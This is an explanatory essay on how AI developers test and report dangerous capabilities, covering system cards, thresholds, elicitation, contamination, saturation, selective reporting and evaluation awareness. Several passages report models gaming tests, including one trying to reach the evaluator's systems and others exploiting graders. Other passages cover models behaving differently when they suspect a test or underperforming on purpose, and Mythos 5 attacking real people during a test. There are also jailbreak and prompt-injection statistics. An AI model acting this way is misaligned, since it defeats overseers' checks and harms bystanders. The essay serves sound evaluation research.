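A developer assessing its own model starts by defining a harm specifically enough to test. It states who the attacker is, what they are trying to do and which of the model's abilities would help them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, separates two threats from chemical and biological weapons. The model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. The two thresholds need different tests, because troubleshooting questions are relevant to CB-1 but reveal little about whether a model has the original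 ideas and judgement that a specialist would supply.

Developers can rarely test the harm itself, so they choose tasks that represent a step towards causing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises reviewers to ask whether each task measures the dangerous ability or something easier. For example, a hacking competition may test puzzle-solving more than the skills needed for a real attack.

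Anthropic's card discloses one such weakness. Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, and one of Anthropic's tests asks the model to design fragments that would pass this screening and assemble into a virus. The automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not, so Anthropic plans to drop the test. A reader who saw only the result, that the model met every criterion for one of ten pathogens, would not know how little weight to give it.

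### Setting a threshold before testing

Developers should decide which scores would worry them before they see any results. Otherwise a company that wants to release a model can always find a reason to call its result safe. In a hypothetical example, McCaslin and colleagues set the threshold on a multiple-choice laboratory test at 60%, the average for science undergraduates. A lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because the test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score would be only weak evidence of that skill and would call for harder tests.

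*MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes work, recommends setting minimum scores in advance, but its own trial did not do so. The system in the trial averaged 0.92, but a minimum of 0.80 on every quality tested would have failed it on two of them, including how it reported limitations. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found a similar gap in July among leading companies, whose safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

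When a developer publishes a threshold, readers can see how close a result was to it. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. If Anthropic had reported only that the model exceeded the threshold on both tasks, readers would not have known that one result was borderline.

### Eliciting the model's best performance

A write-up of elicitation can be useful even if it is only a few lines long, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows. The testers used each model's recommended settings and highest reasoning effort, allowed up to 65,536 tokens (short pieces of text) per call, and ran each automated benchmark three times. On several tests, they classified refusals separately from wrong answers. These details let a reader object that a determined attacker might use a larger budget or better tools. Outside testers can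 be just as clear. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that designs such tests, wrote that it had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filters disabled.

Anthropic ran its CB-1 tests and expert exercises partly on an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, from which it had removed the training to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. But removing safeguards can also make a model perform worse. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without safeguards because OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with them. Anthropic suspects that the scientific weaknesses its experts found were more pronounced in the helpful-only version. Those weaknesses are its main reason for concluding that the model falls short of CB-2, and it says this possible difference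 between versions modestly reduces its confidence in that conclusion.

### Finding a fair comparison

Human experts are usually the most informative baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 against an expert average of 0.221. But experts who are rushed, poorly paid or working without their usual tools will score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. STREAM's reporting criteria therefore cover the experts' time, resources and incentives as well as their qualifications.

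Comparing a model with an earlier one takes less work but risks what McCaslin and colleagues call ratcheting, in which each new model looks acceptable beside the last while the absolute level of danger rises. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 made modest gains over Mythos 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 argued that the model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its disqualifying weaknesses. Both judgements may be right, but a long enough series of modest steps could cross a threshold without any single card showing cause for concern. An occasional trial with people, or a fresh comparison with experts, provides a fixed reference point for judging the series.

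Small differences between models may also come from the testing software. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, so their ranking reversed. Anthropic did not consider the changes meaningful.

### What a score of zero means

Suppose a model fails all 50 tasks in a test. It would be wrong to report that the model cannot do them, because a model that succeeds occasionally can also fail 50 times in a row. If the true success rate is *p* and the results are independent, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

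*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 50 tasks the bound is about 5.8%, and with 300 it is about 1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks, so a developer would need about 3,000 tasks to rule out a success rate above 0.1%. Whether 5.8% is reassuring depends on the threat. If failures happen by chance and an attacker can recognise a success, 20 attempts at that rate give about a 70% chance of at least one success.

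The formula assumes that each task provides new information. Suppose the 50 tasks consist of five similar questions about each of ten experiments, and a model that can't handle an experiment fails all five. The test then contains only ten independent results, and the upper bound rises to about 26%. Running the same 50 tasks six times has a similar problem, because the 300 attempts cover only 50 different tasks. A single fault, such as a broken software tool or a token limit that cuts off every answer, could also cause all 50 failures. Evaluators should therefore report how the tasks are related and whether anyone read the failed attempts to find out what went wrong.

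No sample size can correct for a test of the wrong ability, and the bound applies only to the elicitation the testers used.

METR (2026) had trouble setting an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities when it tested the model before release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a limit quickly, but the model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested. Even if the model had failed all 38, its true success rate could have been as high as 7.6%. METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit from testing alone. It concluded, partly from trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

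### Arguing from the result to the risk

A developer can argue that risk is low because the model lacks a dangerous ability, or because safeguards stop people from using it. Readers need test results to judge the first argument and evidence about the safeguards to judge the second. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses both arguments. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, so the case for releasing them depends on the safeguards in those areas. OpenAI also says that none of the models reaches "High" in AI self-improvement, which is an argument about ability. Developers often treat a model as dangerous without being sure that it is, as Anthropic does with CB-1. This is cautious, but it makes the capability tests less important and the effectiveness of the safeguards more important.

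Numbered claims make a long argument easier to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) defends its conclusion about misaligned models (those that might act against their developers' intentions) with eight main claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that it has considered the relevant threats well enough. A critic can reject one claim and work out how that affects the others. The Frontier Model Forum lists common mistakes to look for, such as treating a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety, ignoring unfavourable data and assuming that attackers won't find simple ways round a safeguard.

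STREAM also calls for reports to state which results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic's decision on CB-2 is harder to judge by this standard. Mythos 5.1 exceeded at least one benchmark of notable capability on both automated tests for that threat, but the company gave more weight to experts who found that the model rarely produced new ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. This weighting is reasonable because the automated tests cover only part of a weapons programme. None of the experts gave the model the top grade on their scale, which was comparable to a world-leading expert, but the card's section on these weapons does not state how many top grades would have reversed the decision.

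### Two passages from one system card

The Mythos 5.1 card gives readers much more information in some places than in others. In one of its CB-2 tests, the model receives RNA sequences with scores from an unnamed experiment. It must then predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Anthropic explains that designing sequences is an early step in many threats, and that success would be necessary but not sufficient for the danger it is worried about. The data are unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

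According to the card, Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had tested 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology, and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, and made eight attempts. Anthropic set two benchmarks, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score, and compared the model's average with them.

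Mythos 5.1 passed the lower benchmark on both design and prediction. It also beat the 90th-percentile human score on prediction, where one of its eight attempts beat the best person. Anthropic concludes that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers". A reader can see that this is slightly generous, because the card does not report that the model's average passed the higher benchmark. A reader can also question the budget, because the model improved on every measure in a separate condition, where Anthropic gave it 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight earlier reports to learn from. The model can therefore do better than the main result shows, but it is unclear whether the budget or the earlier reports helped, because Anthropic changed both at once.

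The card's passage on automated AI research does not let readers check its conclusions. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which it assesses by looking for a sustained doubling of pace that it can attribute to AI. The card reports that internal measures do not show this, but the public version of the August risk report redacts many of those measures. Readers do not learn how close the company is to the threshold, how uncertain the measurements are or how Anthropic separates the effect of AI from that of more staff and computing power. The other threshold is whether the model could replace Anthropic's researchers. The card relies mainly on staff experience for its claim that the model is not close to doing so, and it does not quote specific examples of the model's failures.

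Anthropic offers some public support for its conclusion, including a score on a general capability index, with its margin of error, and outside testing by METR. These help readers judge how capable the model is, but they do not replace the missing measurements of research speed. Anthropic is less confident than it was, partly because its most concrete tests of research ability have become too easy for recent models.

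Publishing a number isn't always enough. In its card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports strong signs of evaluation awareness in 43% of transcripts from one set of behavioural tests. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the test results.

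### How published cards score against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard. For most tests, two of them scored the card independently and the group settled disagreements. They then invited the companies to object.

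Of the 23 criteria in the study's overall comparison, 16 were at least partly met by at least one card, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. Reporting on individual tests was much less complete. OpenAI's best-reported test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met only 5 of 19. Often one company omitted something that another included. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error.

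The missing details could change what a reader concluded. OpenAI's card showed o3 and the older o1 tied at 59% on a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, which suggested no progress. SecureBio ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation only after OpenAI's card came out, so OpenAI could not have flagged the difference then, but the case shows why developers should report the answer format with the score.

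No card met the remaining seven criteria. None gave a sample question, full details of elicitation or concrete results that would have overturned its conclusions. For example, Anthropic reported a private 33-question test on biological weapons knowledge, but readers could not tell whether the questions tested simple facts or planning. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed cards of spring 2025, so the average card then was probably worse. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, and the RNA passage in the Mythos 5.1 card is more informative than much of what they found.

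### Why developers withhold detail

Some test material is hazardous, such as a full question and answer about modifying a pathogen, but developers can often remove the hazardous details and keep the information a reader needs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting biological tests recommends including one example question per benchmark, with details such as the name of the virus removed if necessary. It also recommends that developers report their methods in full when they use a public benchmark.

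Developers also worry about leakage. If test questions appear online, later models may learn the answers during training and score higher without being more capable. This is a strong reason to keep most of a test private, but a weak reason to withhold a single example and no reason to withhold the number of questions or the scoring rule. Disclosing elicitation methods raises a different concern, because a technique that gets better answers from a model may be commercially valuable.

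McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of their items, so writing the report takes little effort if the developer has already done the work. Producing new evidence costs more. In their hypothetical example of a human baseline, the developer pays 15 experts $200 an hour for up to eight hours. That comes to at most $24,000 before bonuses, a small sum for a frontier developer. Time may be the greater obstacle. In another of their examples, export-control approval for a study with human experts takes six to twelve months, longer than the gap between many model releases. Helping outsiders repeat a test is also expensive, according to the Frontier Model Forum, because they may need a near-identical model, the exact prompts and infrastructure that the company cannot safely share.

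STREAM does not penalise a developer for leaving out sensitive details if an independent body has vouched for them. For instance, the body could confirm, without revealing the prompts, that the elicitation followed good practice. Anthropic took a related approach in its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The company showed the redacted text to technical staff and an internal stress-testing team, promised it to some outside reviewers, and said it would ask all the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

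## Checking whether a published result is reliable

Even when a developer reports a test in full, the result can be wrong, or the developer can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct result. Readers can check for six common failures, each of which tends to bias the result in a particular direction. In a test of dangerous ability, weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, while leaked questions make it look more dangerous. Errors that make a model look too safe are usually worse, because a developer has little reason to recheck a model that passed.

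| Failure | Usual effect on the result | Signs in the document |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Ability looks too low | No computing budget or list of tools; refusals counted as wrong answers; a score still rising at the largest budget |
| Leaked questions | Ability looks too high | Public questions older than the model; no comparison with unpublished ones |
| Saturation | Real differences disappear | Several models near the maximum; a conclusion that depends on a few points |
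| Selective reporting | Whichever way suits the developer | No number of runs; a test from the previous card missing without explanation |
| Test does not measure the harm | Could go either way | Exam scores used to support a claim about what people could do |
| Evaluation awareness | Behaviour looks better than in use | Figures for how often the model suspected a test, but none for how that changed its behaviour |

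### Weak elicitation

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much elicitation can vary from user to user. Over eight weeks, participants with AI help used anywhere from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although the work included judging by eye whether cells were healthy. Participants had only four hours of general training in using AI, and Hong and colleagues accept that novices more proficient with AI might have achieved more with the same models. But heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone may not have helped.

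The trial did not compare weak with strong elicitation, because nobody assigned participants to a better method. A developer can make that comparison by running a test at several token budgets. If the score rises from 30% to 38% to 46% as the budget doubles each time, 46% is a minimum, and the system card should not present it as the model's limit. A score that levels off is more reassuring, but only for the method the testers used. Someone may later find a better prompt or tool that raises the score of a model whose card is already published. A claim that a model lacks an ability therefore needs a date, and the developer may have to test the model again.

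### Leaked questions and cheating

Developers train models on vast amounts of web text, which can include test questions and their answers, a problem known as contamination. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 questions have leaked, and a model has memorized all 20 but can answer only half of the rest. It will score 60%, although its success rate on questions it hasn't seen is 50%.

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper on the economics of AI testing, Esposito and Zhang (2026) cite documented cases of contamination in GPT-4, Llama 2 and other leading models. They list the share of reported benchmark progress that is genuine as an open question, so readers have no standard adjustment to apply to published scores. They expect easy questions to leak into training data more often than hard ones, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and share them less widely.

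A developer can search its training data for the test questions, but a simple search will miss paraphrases and translations. The developer can also compare the model's scores on public questions and on new, unpublished ones. A much higher score on the public questions suggests contamination, provided the two sets are equally hard. If the developer writes only that it "checked for contamination" in the model card, readers have little basis for judging the result.

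Models can also cheat during the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to detect cheating in its capability tests, and it treats the results as a lower bound on cheating because the monitor may miss some attempts. In one cybersecurity test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but if it had succeeded, a tester who looked only at the score might have recorded the task as solved. Readers should therefore check whether anyone examined the successful runs as well as the failures.

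### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Suppose two models score 95% and 97% on 100 questions. The margin of error on the difference is about five percentage points, so the result does not show which model is better. If the answer key contains mistakes, even a model that answers every question correctly may score below 100%.

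Esposito and Zhang express the value of a single question for telling leading models apart as:

*d* = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the leading models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, so a question that every model answers, or that every model fails, adds almost nothing. The term *z*, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much leaks or developers tuning their models to the test have spoiled the question. As models improve, the useful questions become the hardest ones, which few experts can write. Models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, within eighteen months of its release.

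The formula is a conceptual model that Esposito and Zhang did not fit to real benchmark results. Their data cover the pay of more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform for AI training and evaluation work. Those doing the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those doing the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that hard questions are expensive but does not show how quickly benchmarks lose their usefulness.

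METR could not set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities using 38 of its hardest software tasks, a problem known as saturation. In a separate, more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. Such tasks can reveal weaknesses after scores have stopped being informative, but they rely on the evaluator's judgement, and their results are hard to turn into a threshold.

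Saturation is especially damaging to safety claims that rest on a model failing an easy test. Once every new model passes, the test can no longer support such claims, and a pass does not prove that a model is dangerous.

### Selective reporting

A developer that runs a test eight times and publishes one result can choose which one to publish. If scores vary by three points from run to run (one standard deviation), the highest of eight will typically be about four points above the average and the lowest about four below. A company might report the highest score to advertise its model's ability, or the lowest to argue that the model is safe. Developers can also choose which tests to report. Even if none of 20 independent comparisons involves a real difference, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

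The trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much such choices can matter even when researchers are careful. Among all participants, AI help made no significant difference to success at growing cells (*p* = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI help and 62.5% without it, a significant difference (*p* = 0.025). A company could have put either result in its summary, but Hong and colleagues had registered the trial before it began and reported both. After the trial ended, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because the supplies they could provide had limited what participants could make. They made this change before the analysts knew who had used AI, and they disclosed it.

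Developers could adopt the same practice by giving a regulator a dated list of planned tests and later accounting for each one. A company could still try a test informally before deciding whether to list it. Esposito and Zhang point out that whoever controls a benchmark can also favour a company by choosing which abilities to include and when to retire questions. Outsiders have little way of knowing how common selective reporting is, because nothing in a system card reveals that a run was left out. They can compare successive cards, though, and ask why a test has disappeared. The developer should give the reason, which may be a good one, such as saturation.

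### Tests that do not measure the harm

Developers often use question-answering scores to support claims about what people could do with a model. The best public evidence on whether this inference holds is still the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI help made no significant difference to how many of the 153 novices completed the core laboratory tasks.

The trial left much more for people to work out than an exam does. Participants received a goal, such as keeping cells alive through three rounds of transfer, but no protocol, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Experts write benchmark questions and describe the problem in the correct technical terms. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group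 became less convinced that the models were helping, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

An expert-level score therefore doesn't prove that a model would enable novices to build a virus, but the trial could also have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had, for a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from the 6.6% seen without AI to 13.2%.

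The AI group also showed signs of partial benefit. A larger share of the group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. People with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into success. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks, so someone starting from nothing would face further obstacles.

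The result is also weak evidence about later models. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make far fewer errors with genetic sequences, and they warn against using the trial to estimate worst-case risk.

In a later and different sort of test, Anthropic had teams of experts work on biological problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The estimate concerns experts doing research on paper, so it cannot be compared with novices' success rates in a laboratory, but it is a reason not to assume that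 the 2025 result still holds. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's higher biological threshold, but asks what score would have crossed it and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

Newer trials would help, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and developers had released new models by then. A practical compromise is to screen models with exams and pay for a trial when a model passes. Until someone runs that trial, the developer can reasonably say it has not ruled out the danger, which is a weaker claim than calling the model safe or dangerous.

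### Evaluation awareness

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research have shown that frontier models can distinguish tests from real use with high reliability. This matters most for tests of what a model chooses to do, such as whether it deceives its user or sabotages a task. A model that recognises a test of its abilities might also deliberately underperform, and AISI has compared ten methods of detecting this.

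In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported the figure in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). According to cheema, Anthropic's investigations found that this model is more aware of its situation than the company's other recent ones, and Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in a model's safety. The problem extends to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic offers to everyone, because it is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

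Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs, so testers have very few runs in which it did not, and little to compare the others with. The figure does not show that the model behaves worse in ordinary use. A model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, and if it is just as suspicious in ordinary use, it might behave the same way in both.

Anthropic's own figure of 43% measures something narrower. The company examined the model's internal activity and scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. As cheema explains, a score of 6 or more means the examiners linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the earlier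 Mythos Preview showed unstated suspicion of being tested in about 29% of transcripts, but that figure may rest on a different measure, so it should not be read as the start of a trend. More worryingly, the model's suspicion rose sharply in tests of high-stakes behaviour such as resisting shutdown, where testers most need to see how it would act outside a test.

Readers need to know not only how often a model suspects a test, but also how often it misbehaves when it does and when it does not. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs when it suspects a test and once in 50 when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour about once in 570 runs. Customers who never arouse its suspicion will see it about eleven times as often. If the model misbehaved equally often in both conditions, the 96% would make no difference.

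The evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce found smaller effects when it kept the tasks the same and changed who the user appeared to be. Behaviour changed little on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Even experts with good access can disagree about why a model behaved well. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in replays of a serious test incident, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement,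 according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

In July 2026, during a test, Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is sensible because a model that wrongly thinks it is in a simulation can do real damage. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects it is in a simulation, since the suspicion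 may have caused it.

Testers can partly address the problem of models recognising tests by making the tests more realistic and checking whether models can still identify them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four models in simulated work at an AI lab and analyses whether the models could tell such scenarios from deployment. Testers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but this is becoming less useful. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they recognised who was asking, but that this is "no longer visible" in newer ones. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness.

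A more direct method is to suppress the model's internal signals of awareness and run the test again. The change in behaviour gives an estimate of how much awareness affected the result, although suppression may miss some signals or disturb the model in other ways. Outsiders can use this method only with deep access. Evaluators can also study ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it does not think they are looking. Steinhardt objected that random samples do not help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, which is a reason to combine tests with samples of ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

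### Would disclosing a benchmark's condition help?

Esposito and Zhang propose that regulators who rely on benchmark scores should require developers to disclose the condition of the benchmark. Developers would state how its difficulty is distributed, how saturated it is, when it was last substantively updated and whether anyone has tested it for contamination. They would also describe the credentials and pay of the experts who wrote the hardest questions. The questions could stay private, because publishing them makes leaks more likely. US state laws require only summaries of results.

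The proposal would work best against saturation. If a card had to state that three earlier models had scored above 90%, a new score of 95% would impress or alarm few readers. A test's age is a weaker guide to its reliability, since a private test may stay sound for years while a public one may leak into training data within days.

The rule would expose developers that had not checked for contamination. A developer's "yes" would still be hard to interpret unless it also published its method and the scores on fresh questions. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk might help enforce the rule if a developer claimed a check that it never ran.

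The other four failures would mostly go undetected, because they come from how developers use a benchmark and what they infer from it. Even on a new, well-written test, testers can give a model too small a budget, and a developer can run the test eight times and publish one result. Hong and colleagues chose the models in their trial for their strong scores on biology benchmarks. Even perfect disclosure about those benchmarks would not have revealed how little the scores predicted success in the laboratory. The date of a benchmark's last update also doesn't show whether a model can recognise it as a test.

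Esposito and Zhang describe transparency as a weak tool that stronger measures depend on. In their mathematical model, disclosing a benchmark's procedures improves it, but disclosing its questions damages it. Both effects are plausible, but they are assumptions of the model, so it cannot show how large they are.

A regulator could make the rule more useful by also requiring developers to report how many tests they planned and ran, and scores at more than one budget. Reporting the number of tests would take little work because developers should already have the records, and the additional scores would mostly require computing time. Requiring developers to measure how evaluation awareness changes behaviour would be harder, because this takes new experiments with access to the model's internal activity, and evaluators have not yet agreed on a method that a regulator could write into a rule.

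## Comparing results from different developers

Two developers can each publish a correct score on the same test and still leave readers unable to tell which model is more dangerous. One may have tested the version it sells, with safeguards on and a single attempt at each task, while the other may have tested a version without safeguards, with search tools and ten attempts. A regulator deciding which developer to question first would need to know how each model was tested before comparing the scores.

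### The number of attempts

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries. With one attempt per task, it scores about 20%. If the tester allows five attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score rises to about 67%, because the chance that all five fail is only 0.8⁵, or 33%. For a success rate *p* and *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

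1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Readers cannot safely use this formula to convert one company's score into another's, because published scores are averages over many tasks. A second model might solve 30% of the tasks every time and never solve the rest. It would score ten points higher than the first model with one attempt per task, but 37 points lower with five. To compare the models, readers need scores from the same number of attempts, or the record of successes and failures on each task.

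Whether the single-attempt score or the chance of at least one success in several attempts is more relevant depends on the threat. A hacker can easily repeat an automated attack, so the chance of succeeding at least once matters most. Someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks on each failure and may not know which of five answers is right, so the single-attempt score is a better guide.

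Tests of safeguards raise the same problem. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes figures from a November contest in which people tried to break models' safeguards. Only 2.8% of attempts worked, but 26% of participants succeeded at least once. The tracker also covers indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance of giving way at least once within 15 different attacks. If the attacks were independent and equally effective, that would be about 17% per attack. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026)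 instead says that attacks succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts", which would mean nearly every attack worked.

### Wording, scoring and safeguards

Small changes in a question can change a score substantially. KaBLE, a benchmark described in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), tests whether models can distinguish knowledge from belief. Newer models were 95% accurate when a question attributed a false belief to another person, but only 62.6% accurate when it attributed one to the user. Two companies whose questions differed only in this way could report very different scores for the same model.

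A developer could honestly publish results under any of several scoring rules, and the choice can change which model ranks higher. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more false answers, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*. If one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 27 right, and another answers all 100 and gets 60 right, the second ranks higher on correct answers, 60 to 27. The first ranks higher if the tester counts only wrong answers, 3 to 40, or subtracts wrong answers from right ones with refusals counted as zero, 24 to 20.

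Scores also depend on whether developers check the automatic grading. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, searched the logs of its own agent tests and found that some models had obtained existing solutions or exploited weaknesses in the grading. A developer that reads its logs and doesn't count such runs as successes will report a lower score for the same model than one that relies on the automatic grader.

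Safeguards can matter more than any of this. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, because the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. That is a sensible way to measure ability, but comparing the results with another company's score for a protected model would be unfair. It would also be a mistake to compare safety ratings from ordinary use with ratings under attack. Stanford HAI reports that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the AILuminate safety benchmark in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to get round its safeguards.

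### Different meanings of the same word

Developers and testers also use the term "hallucination rate" for different measurements. On one leaderboard, which counts false information in summaries of news articles, the rates of the top 15 models range from 1.8% to 5.4%. On AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, the rates of 26 models range from 22% to 94%. A company that reports a rate of 5% may have chosen the easier task.

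"Cheating" is just as ambiguous. AISI counts any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes to achieve a task's goal. By that definition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Gray Swan's figure for a later model, GPT-6.2 Sol, is 1.1%. The later model may well be more honest, but these figures can't establish that because the tasks were different. AISI's were hacking exercises in which models search simulated systems for hidden strings of text, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* explains, while Gray Swan gives agents ordinary work.

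Risk thresholds have the same problem because each company writes its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biological tests by the threshold they help assess, "High" or "Critical". Anthropic uses thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2. A reader has to compare the definitions before ranking a model reported below "Critical" against one reported below CB-2.

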